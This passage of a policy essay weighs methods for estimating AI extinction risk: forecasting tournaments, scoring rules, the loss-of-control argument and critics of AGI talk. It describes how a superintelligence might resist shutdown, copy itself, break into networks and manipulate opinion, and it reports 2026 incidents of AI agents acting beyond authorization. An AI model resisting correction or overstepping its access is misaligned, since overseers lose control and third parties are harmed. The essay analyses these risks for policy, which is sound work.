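Narayanan and Kapoor think modelling is no better a basis for estimating extinction risk. Several researchers have tried to predict how much computing power a machine with human-level ability would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain. But they have to guess how much a brain uses, and the answer wouldn't show whether people could control the machine.

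The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the question into steps instead. His estimates, as Rose Hadshar lists them in a summary written with the Forecasting Research Institute, were:

- 65 per cent that highly capable AI systems of the worrying kind become possible and affordable;
- 80 per cent that people then have strong incentives to build and deploy them;
- 40 per cent that systems which don't seek power are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that do;
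- 65 per cent that some deployed systems then seek power in ways that do, say, more than $1 trillion of damage.

Multiplying the estimates for each step gives a probability of about 14 per cent by 2070. If each estimate were ten percentage points higher, the product would be 25 per cent, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 6 per cent. A critic can identify which step they think is wrong, but the estimate for every step is still a judgement.

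### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022, gives the fullest picture of what such judgements look like. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it the best-executed exercise of its kind. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on near-term political and economic questions. The others were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. Participants forecast individually, discussed their forecasts in teams and wrote out their reasons, with prizes for good explanations.

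The organisers could not pay participants in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for forecasts about years after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which people earn more the better they predict one another's forecasts. Two of the researchers involved had already co-written *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), which says that forecasting tournaments are a poor fit for existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly.

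For the tournament, extinction meant a world population below 5,000, and a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 per cent of people within five years. The median forecasts for AI were as follows.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

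People within each group also disagreed. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.25 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 12 per cent or more. Among superforecasters, the upper quartile was 1 per cent and the lower quartile was too close to zero to see on the graph. Only 29 AI experts answered, so each quarter of them is about seven people.

The experts may also have been unrepresentative. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 42 per cent of experts of all kinds, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a more general bias among AI researchers, who often enter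 the field because they believe that AI can change the world.

Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088 per cent among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24 per cent among the top fifth of AI experts, who numbered only five. Skill at this kind of prediction could be a sign of better judgement, but superforecasters beat experts at it mainly by predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

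Few participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically. It is less puzzling, they say, if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result was likely to embarrass them. Consistent with the second explanation, the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried others would be about the long run.

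The disagreement about probability affected priorities less than one might expect. The organisers asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, even though their median estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of eight. Superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when asked, in the survey after the tournament, how to spend $50 billion in a world that had not yet spent anything on these risks.

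### Why the two camps stayed apart

People might fail to agree because they haven't listened to each other. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 by bringing together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by other effective altruists. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

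The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many participants said the arguments they had heard were not why they changed their estimates. Each group could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap between them.

The two groups also largely agreed that powerful AI is coming. The median forecast in each was about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group 40 per cent, that AI would have a severe effect within the next thousand years, such as extinction,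 a large fall in population or very low well-being.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about the reference class. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. Both observations are true, and choosing between them takes the kind of judgement that Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can justify to a sceptic.

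The two groups also differed over abstract reasoning. The worried participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help to predict the future. It would take a demonstration to move the sceptics. One of the best questions the participants found was whether independent evaluators would report, by 2030, that an AI system can do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Even so, the institute expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups.

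A reader of the study suggested that the difference may come from the positions people have to defend. Someone who expects the world to go on much as before can point to history, while someone who predicts a break with history needs a theory. If so, the preference for theory isn't evidence of bias. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason for making them.

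### Whether a track record can settle it

When forecasters can't explain their numbers, we can still check their track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that this won't work for rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never reports less than 1 per cent, even when the true probability is 1 in a million.

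F is the better forecaster, so they ask how many forecasts one would need to score before F had a 95 per cent chance of coming out ahead. They put the number at about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, they put it at about a trillion. They conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare events.

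Those numbers depend on the assumption that F and G answer different questions. Each forecaster then has good and bad luck on thousands of ordinary events, which hides the tiny difference in skill. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor compare that difference with a variance of about 0.1 in each forecaster's scores, which is the right comparison only if the two sets of scores are independent.

Suppose that F and G answer the same questions instead. They give identical answers, and so get identical scores, whenever the true probability is at least 1 per cent. They differ on about 1 question in 100. With the logarithmic score, F's average advantage across all questions is about 0.01² ÷ 4, or 0.000025. The variance of the difference between their scores happens to be about 0.000025 too. For a 95 per cent chance of being ahead, F's advantage must be about 1.64 times its standard error, so the number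 of questions is roughly

N ≈ 1.64² × 0.000025 ÷ 0.000025² ≈ 108,000.

Calculating with the Brier score gives about 80,000 shared questions, so the requirement is around 100,000, a thousandth of the smaller of the original figures. No real forecaster has a record that long, and the 2022 tournament had 172 questions.

But only about 1,000 of the 100,000 questions help distinguish F from G, since the two agree on the rest. Someone who asked only about events with true probabilities below 1 per cent would need about 1,000 questions. Distinguishing a forecaster who says 1 per cent from one who says 1 in a million is easier still. If none of 300 independent events of the same kind happened, that result would be about 20 times as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher, because 0.99<sup>300</sup> is about 0.05.

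A scoring rule can expose someone who exaggerates rare events if there are enough similar events to score. Human extinction from AI doesn't provide 300 independent events, and someone who is good at predicting earthquakes or coups may not be good at predicting it. This reference class problem is a better reason to distrust track records here than the enormous sample sizes required.

Scott Alexander observes in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that if people are still alive in 2100, it will be hard to say who was right. The chance of survival is 99.62 per cent by the superforecasters' median estimate and 97 per cent by the AI experts', so survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03.

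Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then occurs, so they think an uncertain forecaster should lean towards the high end. This overstates the effect, because a forecaster who considers 1 in a million, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 equally plausible gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.34 per cent. They say the middle value, about 34 times lower, may be closer to what people mean by a true belief. But expected-value calculations also require the average, so using it in cost-benefit analysis isn't a bias.

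The Forecasting Research Institute has since graded the 38 tournament questions with known outcomes. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, that AI systems would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when they did so. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. Over all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual did no better than a simple rule that extends current trends.

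Narayanan and Kapoor had written that anyone who takes these estimates seriously should prefer the superforecasters'. The grades don't support that preference on AI. They don't support the worried experts' view of extinction either, because accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Very low estimates have a weakness that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe. When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they really give its probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. The theory behind it could be false, the model could leave something out, or someone could have made a mistake in the arithmetic. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

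P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

Suppose an argument puts a risk at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is. The possibility of a flaw alone contributes a risk of 1 in a million. The overall estimate is therefore about 1 in a million, a thousand times the argument's figure, and lowering that figure to 1 in a trillion would hardly change it. Ord and colleagues used risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case.

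The formula sometimes helps people who worry about AI, because a critic who puts the risk of extinction at 1 in a million has to be extremely sure of their reasons. It weakens arguments for high estimates in the same way. Suppose an argument, if sound, makes AI 95 per cent likely to kill everyone, and someone would otherwise put the risk at 2 per cent. If the argument is 60 per cent likely to be sound, the overall probability is 58 per cent; if it is 10 per cent likely, the overall probability is 11 per cent. Even if a sound argument would make extinction certain, someone who would otherwise put the risk at 10 per cent must be almost 99 per cent sure that the argument is sound to reach 99 per cent overall. Few multi-step arguments about the future deserve that much confidence.

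The formula can't produce an estimate by itself, because someone has to supply P(A) and P(X|not A). Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about unknown unknowns in general. A model can't calculate the probability that it is wrong, or how large the risk would be if it were. A forecaster who follows the advice of Ord and colleagues therefore ends up with a guess, although a more consistent one.

### What is gained by stating a number

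Forecasters reply that people who avoid numbers still make claims about probability, only vaguer ones. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", but one reader may take "negligible" to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a billion.

Numbers also make it possible to catch inconsistencies that words like "very unlikely" would hide. Suppose a sceptic puts extinction by AI at 1 in a million, and gives a 1 per cent chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happens, the sceptic's estimate of extinction can't consistently rise above 1 in 10,000, because 1 per cent of anything higher would exceed 1 in a million. A sceptic who would put the risk much higher than that after such an attack should be more worried today.

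Repeated forecasts can also show whether opinions are changing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers that the same people gave nine months apart about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. On a ten-level scale, where 8 is a technology like electricity, superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Narayanan and Kapoor had doubted that evidence would shift forecasters' beliefs about extinction. Evidence can more easily shift forecasts of AI's effects on society, because people can watch those effects as they happen.

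But answers about extinction depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the institute asked American college graduates for a percentage, their median for extinction by AI before 2100 was 2 per cent. In a follow-up, it gave examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median was then 1 in 30 million, as titotal recounts. The first figure is 600,000 times the second, so at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of more than 700. An employee of the institute guessed that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible to this effect, but the tournament didn't test that.

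Officials can also misread numbers. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor think this shows how experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague feelings. Even the Forecasting Research Institute misreported one of its own results. In 2025 it gave a 23 per cent probability that AI progress would be rapid by 2030, but the average expert had predicted that 23 per cent of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to events. The institute corrected its wording after a reader objected, according to an update in the comments on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

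Conditional estimates avoid some of these problems. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity by 2100. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimate as 2 per cent if progress to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. The probability of extinction would be lower. The rapid-progress estimate is slightly below the one AI experts gave in 2022 for the same kind of event without assuming rapid progress, so the choice of panel seems to matter about as much as what its members know. A policymaker may learn more from the ratio between the two scenarios than from either estimate, since it suggests that the speed of progress is worth monitoring. But the same forecasters gave both estimates, and they could be wrong about the ratio too.

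### What a government could tell its citizens

Narayanan and Kapoor's last objection appeals to public justification, which they take to mean that people's freedom should not be limited because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Any particular probability of extinction looks like such a belief, since informed participants' estimates in the tournament still ranged from nearly zero to more than 12 per cent after four months of discussion. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the restriction, which is why they list reasons forecasters might overestimate the risk and set aside reasons forecasters might underestimate it.

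This is a strong objection to using a contested number to justify a law, but a weaker one to the law itself, which may have other justifications. Suppose tests show that a model can help people attack power grids. A minister could point to the tests when answering those who want to release the model openly, and add that nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. A citizen who puts the risk of extinction at 1 in a million could accept that argument. The principle also covers only limits on freedom, so people whom the state leaves exposed to a danger have no complaint under it, even if the state relied on an equally controversial belief that the danger is small. Price replies along these lines that rough and contested probabilities are normal in risk management, and that nobody can avoid them when doing nothing is an option.

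Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to respond faster to new evidence and to adopt policies that suit a range of possible estimates and help on balance even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they say are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader commenting on the essay asked how they could know this. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and a policy ought to do well whether the risk is high or negligible.

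The reader is right that when Narayanan and Kapoor claim restrictions increase the risk, they need the same kind of support they demand from forecasters. They could drop the claim and still oppose restrictions by arguing that the burden of proof lies with those who want them. But then they would have to answer Price's argument that the burden should fall on whoever risks the worse mistake.

Policies that suit a range of risk estimates seem to appeal to people on both sides of the debate. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) found that people with fundamentally different expectations about AI's long-term course largely agree on near-term policy priorities. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI soon surpasses humans, while Narayanan and Kapoor view AI as a normal technology.

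Governments that use a range need to know what it leaves out. The quartiles from 2022 show how much people's best guesses differ, but each person is also uncertain. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts of AI progress to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. A range also doesn't show how much a policy would reduce the risk. Astronomers can estimate what asteroids would do if nobody tried to stop them, but another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI has no such baseline, since companies make their systems controllable partly in order to sell them.

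Some policy decisions would be the same across a wide range of risk estimates. The $100 billion policy in the earlier example had a threshold of 0.0125 per cent. The superforecasters' median is 30 times that, and the AI experts' is 240 times. A government could adopt the policy without deciding which group to believe, although it would still have to defend the assumption that the policy removes a hundredth of the risk. If the policy cost $10 trillion, the threshold would be 1.25 per cent, which lies between the two medians. To adopt it, the government would have to explain to the people who bore the cost why it trusted the AI experts over the superforecasters, and the grades so far would not provide a good reason.

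## What abstract arguments can and cannot tell a policymaker

An official who trusts none of the estimates can still examine the reasoning behind them. Swoboda and colleagues find two main routes to extinction in the literature. People might cause it through accidents or misuse of AI, for instance by using it to make a biological weapon, or an AI system might escape human control and pursue goals incompatible with human survival. The misuse risk is already partly concrete, since researchers showed in 2022 that a system designed to find medicines could easily generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. The literature pays more attention to escape from human control, and the argument that this could cause extinction is still largely abstract.

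### The argument for loss of control

The standard argument can be reduced to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Capable AI systems pursue goals, planning and acting over many steps.
2. Those goals may be wrong, because people find it hard to specify exactly what they want.
3. Most goals reward keeping control. A system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and gains resources.
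4. A sufficiently capable system could stop people from correcting it or shutting it down.
5. Therefore, people could lose control of an AI system.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the problem of wrong goals with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Philosophers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that most final goals, however different, lead to the same intermediate ones, such as keeping control. An AI that schedules trains and one that designs drugs would both fail at their tasks if someone switched them off, so both have an incentive to prevent that, even if neither values its own survival.

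If the premises are true, it follows only that people *could* lose control, so an official would still have a lot to find out.

| Premise | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Capable systems pursue goals | Which systems do this, for how long, and with access to what |
| The goals may be wrong | How often, how badly, and whether tests before release would reveal it |
| Most goals reward keeping control | Whether trained systems act on this incentive, and whether developers can train them not to |
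| A capable system could resist correction | When a system will be able to, and which safeguards would still work |

The claim about most goals covers every goal one can imagine, but developers don't choose goals at random, so people often read too much into it. A company could try to train a system to stop whenever someone asks, or to finish a job by six o'clock and then do nothing. Only experiments can show whether that would work. A system may also have an incentive and not act on it, just as most taxi drivers stop at red lights even though they would finish more journeys by ignoring them.

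To conclude that loss of control would lead to extinction, the argument needs a further premise, that the system would then do something that kills everyone. To show that the risk is urgent, it also needs a premise about speed. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to improve its own intelligence would get better at improving it, so its abilities might quickly surpass those of humans. Someone who accepts the four premises but rejects Good's suggestion could expect many small failures over several decades, with time to repair each one.

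A policymaker also can't tell from the argument which remedy to choose. A government could ban companies from building such systems, pay for research on specifying goals, require developers to train systems to accept correction, or limit which computers and accounts an AI system can access. Each remedy targets a different premise. Someone who accepts all four premises still has to find out which remedy works best and what it costs.

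### When "if" turns into "then"

Arguments about future technology often go wrong after they reach a modest conclusion like this one. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007), a critique of ethical writing about nanotechnology and human enhancement, describes how this happens. A sentence begins with a technology that might be possible and ends with a consequence that needs attention now, by which point the reader has started to treat the technology as inevitable.

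One of Nordmann's examples is about immortality. It is fair to say that if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the shortened version, anyone who doubts that research will conquer ageing soon is already complicit in murder. This version leaves out the "if" and so skips the question of whether the research can succeed.

Extrapolation can have the same effect. At a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, participants noted that patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 about four years later. The draft minutes suggested that, at a similar rate of progress, patients might communicate at close to the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that no existing trend led from controlling a device by concentrating to communicating thoughts. Scott Alexander describes a series of GPT models, each more intelligent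 than the one before, and one can likewise ask whether the last step belongs to the same trend as the earlier ones.

An official can check for this mistake by restating the advice as an "if" statement. Suppose an adviser says that superintelligence may arrive by 2030, so the government must license developers by 2029. Restated, the advice is that if superintelligence will arrive by 2030, the government must license developers by 2029. The urgency of licensing then depends on how likely superintelligence is by 2030, unless licensing would be worthwhile anyway.

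Nordmann contrasts such reasoning with the response to global warming, where the public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it. He accuses Bostrom of reversing the burden of proof. In 2006 Bostrom wrote that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could easily be false. Nordmann reads this as a step from "we cannot rule it out" to "it is as likely as not", but in the passage he quotes, Bostrom concludes only that the possibility is important to consider. That conclusion looks sound in hindsight, since even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration expected powerful AI by 2100.

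Nordmann also makes an exception for visions of the future that underpin research someone is already funding. He thinks people can reasonably examine such a vision without deciding whether it will come true. In early 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that performs well across a wide range of tasks, as people do. By Nordmann's standard, an official may therefore ask OpenAI what it would do if it succeeded, but can't assume that it will.

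Some philosophers object to any general rule against speculation. They argue that if ethicists considered only technologies that already exist or seem likely, scientists would have no ethical guidance while deciding what to develop. An unlikely outcome can also be worth preparing for if it would be bad enough. These philosophers judge a discussion by how much good it does, regardless of whether it is speculative.

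This is a good reply to anyone who wants ethicists to stop speculating. But ethicists still need to keep the "if", because nobody can weigh an unlikely outcome properly after forgetting that it is unlikely. Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, accepts speculation about future technologies as long as authors make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, but he considers it exploratory philosophy rather than applied ethics. A ministry could similarly use speculative work to decide what to investigate, and require other evidence before it restricts anyone.

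### Determinism, precision and neutrality

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated systems, made three related criticisms of the AI debate in a position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). Loi, Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to the attention that AGI and superintelligence receive and to two schools of thought they associate with that attention, effective altruism and longtermism. They define effective altruism as combining an evidence-based approach to doing good with impartial calculation. Longtermism holds that effects on the far future should dominate decisions.

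They accuse people of technological determinism, meaning that people assume AGI is coming and then treat it as a constraint on every other choice. As a result, they argue, citizens discuss how to align a superintelligence with human values instead of whether anyone should build it. This criticism applies to the philosopher's numbered argument described earlier, which starts from the claim that humanity will develop superintelligence sooner or later. It applies less well to the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause, since people who ask companies to stop believe that stopping is possible.

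Loi and colleagues go too far when they say the assumption is not based on evidence. They quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who estimate that the effective cognitive labour of AI models is growing more than twentyfold a year and infer that business as usual would require this growth to nearly stop. The estimate may be wrong and the trend may end, but people can check both. A government can also use a trend to forecast what companies will do if nobody intervenes, and then decide whether to intervene.

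The charge of false precision is mostly about treating polls of experts as if they measured frequencies, and it overlaps with the previous section's doubts about unreliable probabilities. It doesn't apply to the four premises, which contain no numbers. But Loi and colleagues add that quantitative methods may favour risks with short causal chains, because those are easier to model. They describe a longer chain, in which human rights violations erode democracy, governments then fail to coordinate, and humanity can't deal with existential threats. They call this a comparably plausible path to the collapse of civilization and say that longtermists give it far less attention.

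They admit that showing how common such a bias is would take empirical research. Their own chain is also abstract. It names no country, date or frequency, and their probability judgement, "comparably plausible", has no more support than the ones they criticize. The example does show that abstract reasoning isn't unique to people who worry about superintelligence, and that officials should look at several paths to disaster before concentrating on one.

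The charge of illusory neutrality is the most useful of the three to a policymaker. Almost everyone agrees that human extinction would be bad, so a policy that aims to prevent it can look neutral. Suppose a government could reduce the risk equally by licensing large developers or by making all developers liable for damage. Licensing might protect established companies from new competitors, while liability might drive out developers who can't afford insurance. A policymaker can't choose between them just by agreeing that extinction is bad.

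Loi and colleagues also argue that expected-value calculations leave out dignity and justice because these are hard to quantify, and that concern about extinction will conflict with concern about present harms as long as such methods dominate. This is true of calculations that multiply a small probability by an almost infinite number of future people, but not of Shulman and Thornley's, which succeeds even if one counts only people alive today. Concern about extinction also doesn't have to rest on calculation, since someone who cares about rights can object that AI companies are exposing people to a danger they never agreed to. Loi and colleagues allow for this objection when they accept that future people matter and reject only the mathematics.

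### What talk of AGI adds

Other critics focus on the term AGI. In the subtitle of his 2025 Journal of Cyber Policy article, *Artificial General Intelligence*, Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, published by Tech Policy Press, similarly argues that AGI is too poorly defined to be a practical research goal and draws researchers and policymakers away from clearer ones. It cites a poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 77 per cent of respondents prioritized AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over the direct pursuit of AGI.

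The poll shows what researchers want to build, but not that they think warnings about AGI are misguided. Someone terrified of AGI would presumably have given the same answer as someone who considers it a fantasy.

The complaint about definitions matters more. A law that takes effect "when AGI arrives" would lead to disputes about whether it had arrived. But the argument that people could lose control of AI can be made without the term. It assumes a system that can act without supervision and resist correction in the particular setting where people use it, and such a system might be poor at many other things. Legislators can avoid the vague term and still address the danger by writing rules about specific abilities.

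In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2025) argues that belief in AGI leads to needlessly complicated regulation, and that the greatest danger from AI is misplaced faith in very brittle systems. People who hear that AI will have superhuman abilities within ten years may conclude that today's AI is good enough for tasks it can't handle. He would rather discuss the Chevrolet Corvair, whose design outpaced its safety and led to important changes in how companies built cars.

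Salvaggio bases this on his experience of policy meetings and doesn't measure whether warnings increase trust. They could also reduce it, since someone who expects an AI to deceive people may check its work more carefully. A system brittle enough to fail at ordinary tasks can still do serious damage. His advice to include design and corporate decisions in any safety analysis is sound whether warnings increase or reduce trust. When an AI system does something nobody wanted, investigators should ask who gave it access as well as what goal it was pursuing.

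### Whether people would stop it in time

Some sceptics accept for the sake of argument that dangerous systems are possible, but say that people would prevent the worst. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct two such arguments from newspapers, blogs and interviews, and find neither convincing. One of Swoboda's co-authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute.

Defenders of what Swoboda and colleagues call the argument from human frailty claim that AI endangers humanity only in combination with human failings such as recklessness, malice or lack of foresight. They conclude that society has little need to study AI takeovers, because it already has good reasons to reduce those failings. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may have to study takeovers to learn which failings matter most. They add that a defender can make the argument irrefutable by describing every bad outcome as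 human frailty. For example, if several researchers each publish something harmless and the results prove dangerous in combination, a defender can call their failure to coordinate a frailty. But the claim is then trivially true and gives no guidance.

The other argument is that humanity would pass several checkpoints before a disaster and could stop at any of them. Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful, malevolent computer was "don't build one". Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that even a superintelligence would need people to supply electricity and chips, so it would want to keep them alive until the whole economy was automated. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice what was happening and turn the computers off. He has since warned that AI poses an existential risk, mainly through malicious use.

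Swoboda and colleagues think that any checkpoint after superintelligence arrives would come too late. Such a system could make money on financial markets, manipulate public opinion, break into protected networks and keep copies of itself in many places. It would also expect attempts to shut it down and would prepare for them.

This reply has the same fault that they find in the argument from human frailty. They use Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. One can then answer any safeguard a critic proposes by saying that a superintelligence would have foreseen it. That answer almost follows from the definition, and it has little bearing on a system that is better than people at programming and worse at keeping a power station running. Officials will probably encounter systems with such uneven abilities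 first.

Their case is stronger on the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence. People would have to recognize that a system was about to become dangerous and then agree not to build it. Developers have been surprised by abilities they didn't predict, and no leading company joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023. But that request was voluntary, and companies might obey a law that required a pause. The checkpoints argument works only if someone has prepared to use them, so a sceptic who relies on it has a reason to support monitoring.

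### Early warnings and the incidents of 2026

An abstract argument can describe a failure before it happens. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro wrote in 2008 that AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, and Bostrom developed the idea in 2014. An official who looked only at accident records in those years would have found no such failures and would not have known what to look for.

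Researchers can test the argument by checking whether an AI system stops a task when told to, stays within its permitted access, and acts differently when it seems to be unobserved. If a system passes such tests repeatedly, that is evidence against the worry, at least for systems of that kind. Answering the 2023 collaboration's question about self-copying and shutdown would take tests like these.

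In 2026 developers disclosed that AI agents had taken actions nobody had authorized. Christiano's two examples, the Hugging Face hack and the attempt to plant malicious code, support the early warnings. They show that AI agents can now carry out long sequences of actions, that some of those actions are harmful and go beyond what people authorized, and that some give the agents access to other people's computers. Anyone who dismissed these possibilities as science fiction in 2023 should change their mind about that part of the argument.

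The cases are weaker evidence for instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals lead AI systems to seek control. An agent might break into a computer because its goal was wrong, because it misunderstood the limits of a task, or because someone set those limits carelessly. To confirm instrumental convergence, investigators would have to find agents with many different goals seeking access or avoiding shutdown because doing so helped them achieve those goals. An agent that takes an illegal shortcut in one task supports the narrower conclusion that developers can't yet rely on agents to respect limits.

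The cases also don't show that people have lost control permanently, since the developers found out what had happened and reported it. That is only slightly reassuring, because incidents that nobody noticed would not have been reported. And a successful hack doesn't show that an AI system could kill everyone, run power stations and chip factories without human help, or defeat a government that was trying to stop it.

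The incidents should raise someone's estimate of extinction risk more if they would be surprising in a world where AI never causes extinction. Suppose an official puts the risk at 1 per cent, and thinks such incidents would be 90 per cent likely by 2026 if AI were going to cause extinction and 60 per cent likely if it were not. The incidents should then raise her estimate to about 1.5 per cent. If she put that second figure at 10 per cent instead of 60, her estimate should rise to about 8 per cent. People who always expected careless companies to release unreliable agents can therefore take the incidents seriously without becoming much more worried about extinction. They still have good reason to want better safeguards, because hacking does damage even if AI never causes extinction.

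### The cost of detail

Someone who finds the general argument too vague may want a story with names and dates. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, follows a fictional AI company as it automates its own research and China steals one of its models. In one of its two endings, AI wipes out humanity. Readers can picture these events far more easily than instrumental convergence.

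The detail makes the story more vivid and less probable, because everything the authors add is something else that has to happen. Suppose that a scenario has five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole sequence is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

If a story about AI risk has five steps, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the whole story has about a 33 per cent chance of coming true. A reader who finds every step convincing might still conclude that it will probably happen. With ten such steps, the probability falls to about 11 per cent.

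The 33 per cent is the probability of this particular route, and a sceptic who treats it as the probability of the outcome makes the opposite mistake. If China fails to steal the model, another country might steal it, or the company might release it. Suppose that half the time a step fails, another event has the same effect. Each step's chance of being completed then rises from 80 to 90 per cent, and the chance of reaching the outcome by some version of the route rises to about 59 per cent. The general claim that people could lose control of AI is at least as probable as any particular story in which they do.

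But a detailed scenario is easier to check than a general claim. If a step doesn't happen by its given date, readers can see that the forecast was wrong and ask whether the rest still makes sense. A scenario can also be useful to people who don't believe it. Nordmann doesn't object to improbable stories that people use to think a problem through, as Descartes did with his deceiving demon. A ministry could rehearse what it would do if someone stole a powerful model, even if it thought the rest of *AI 2027* was nonsense.

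## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

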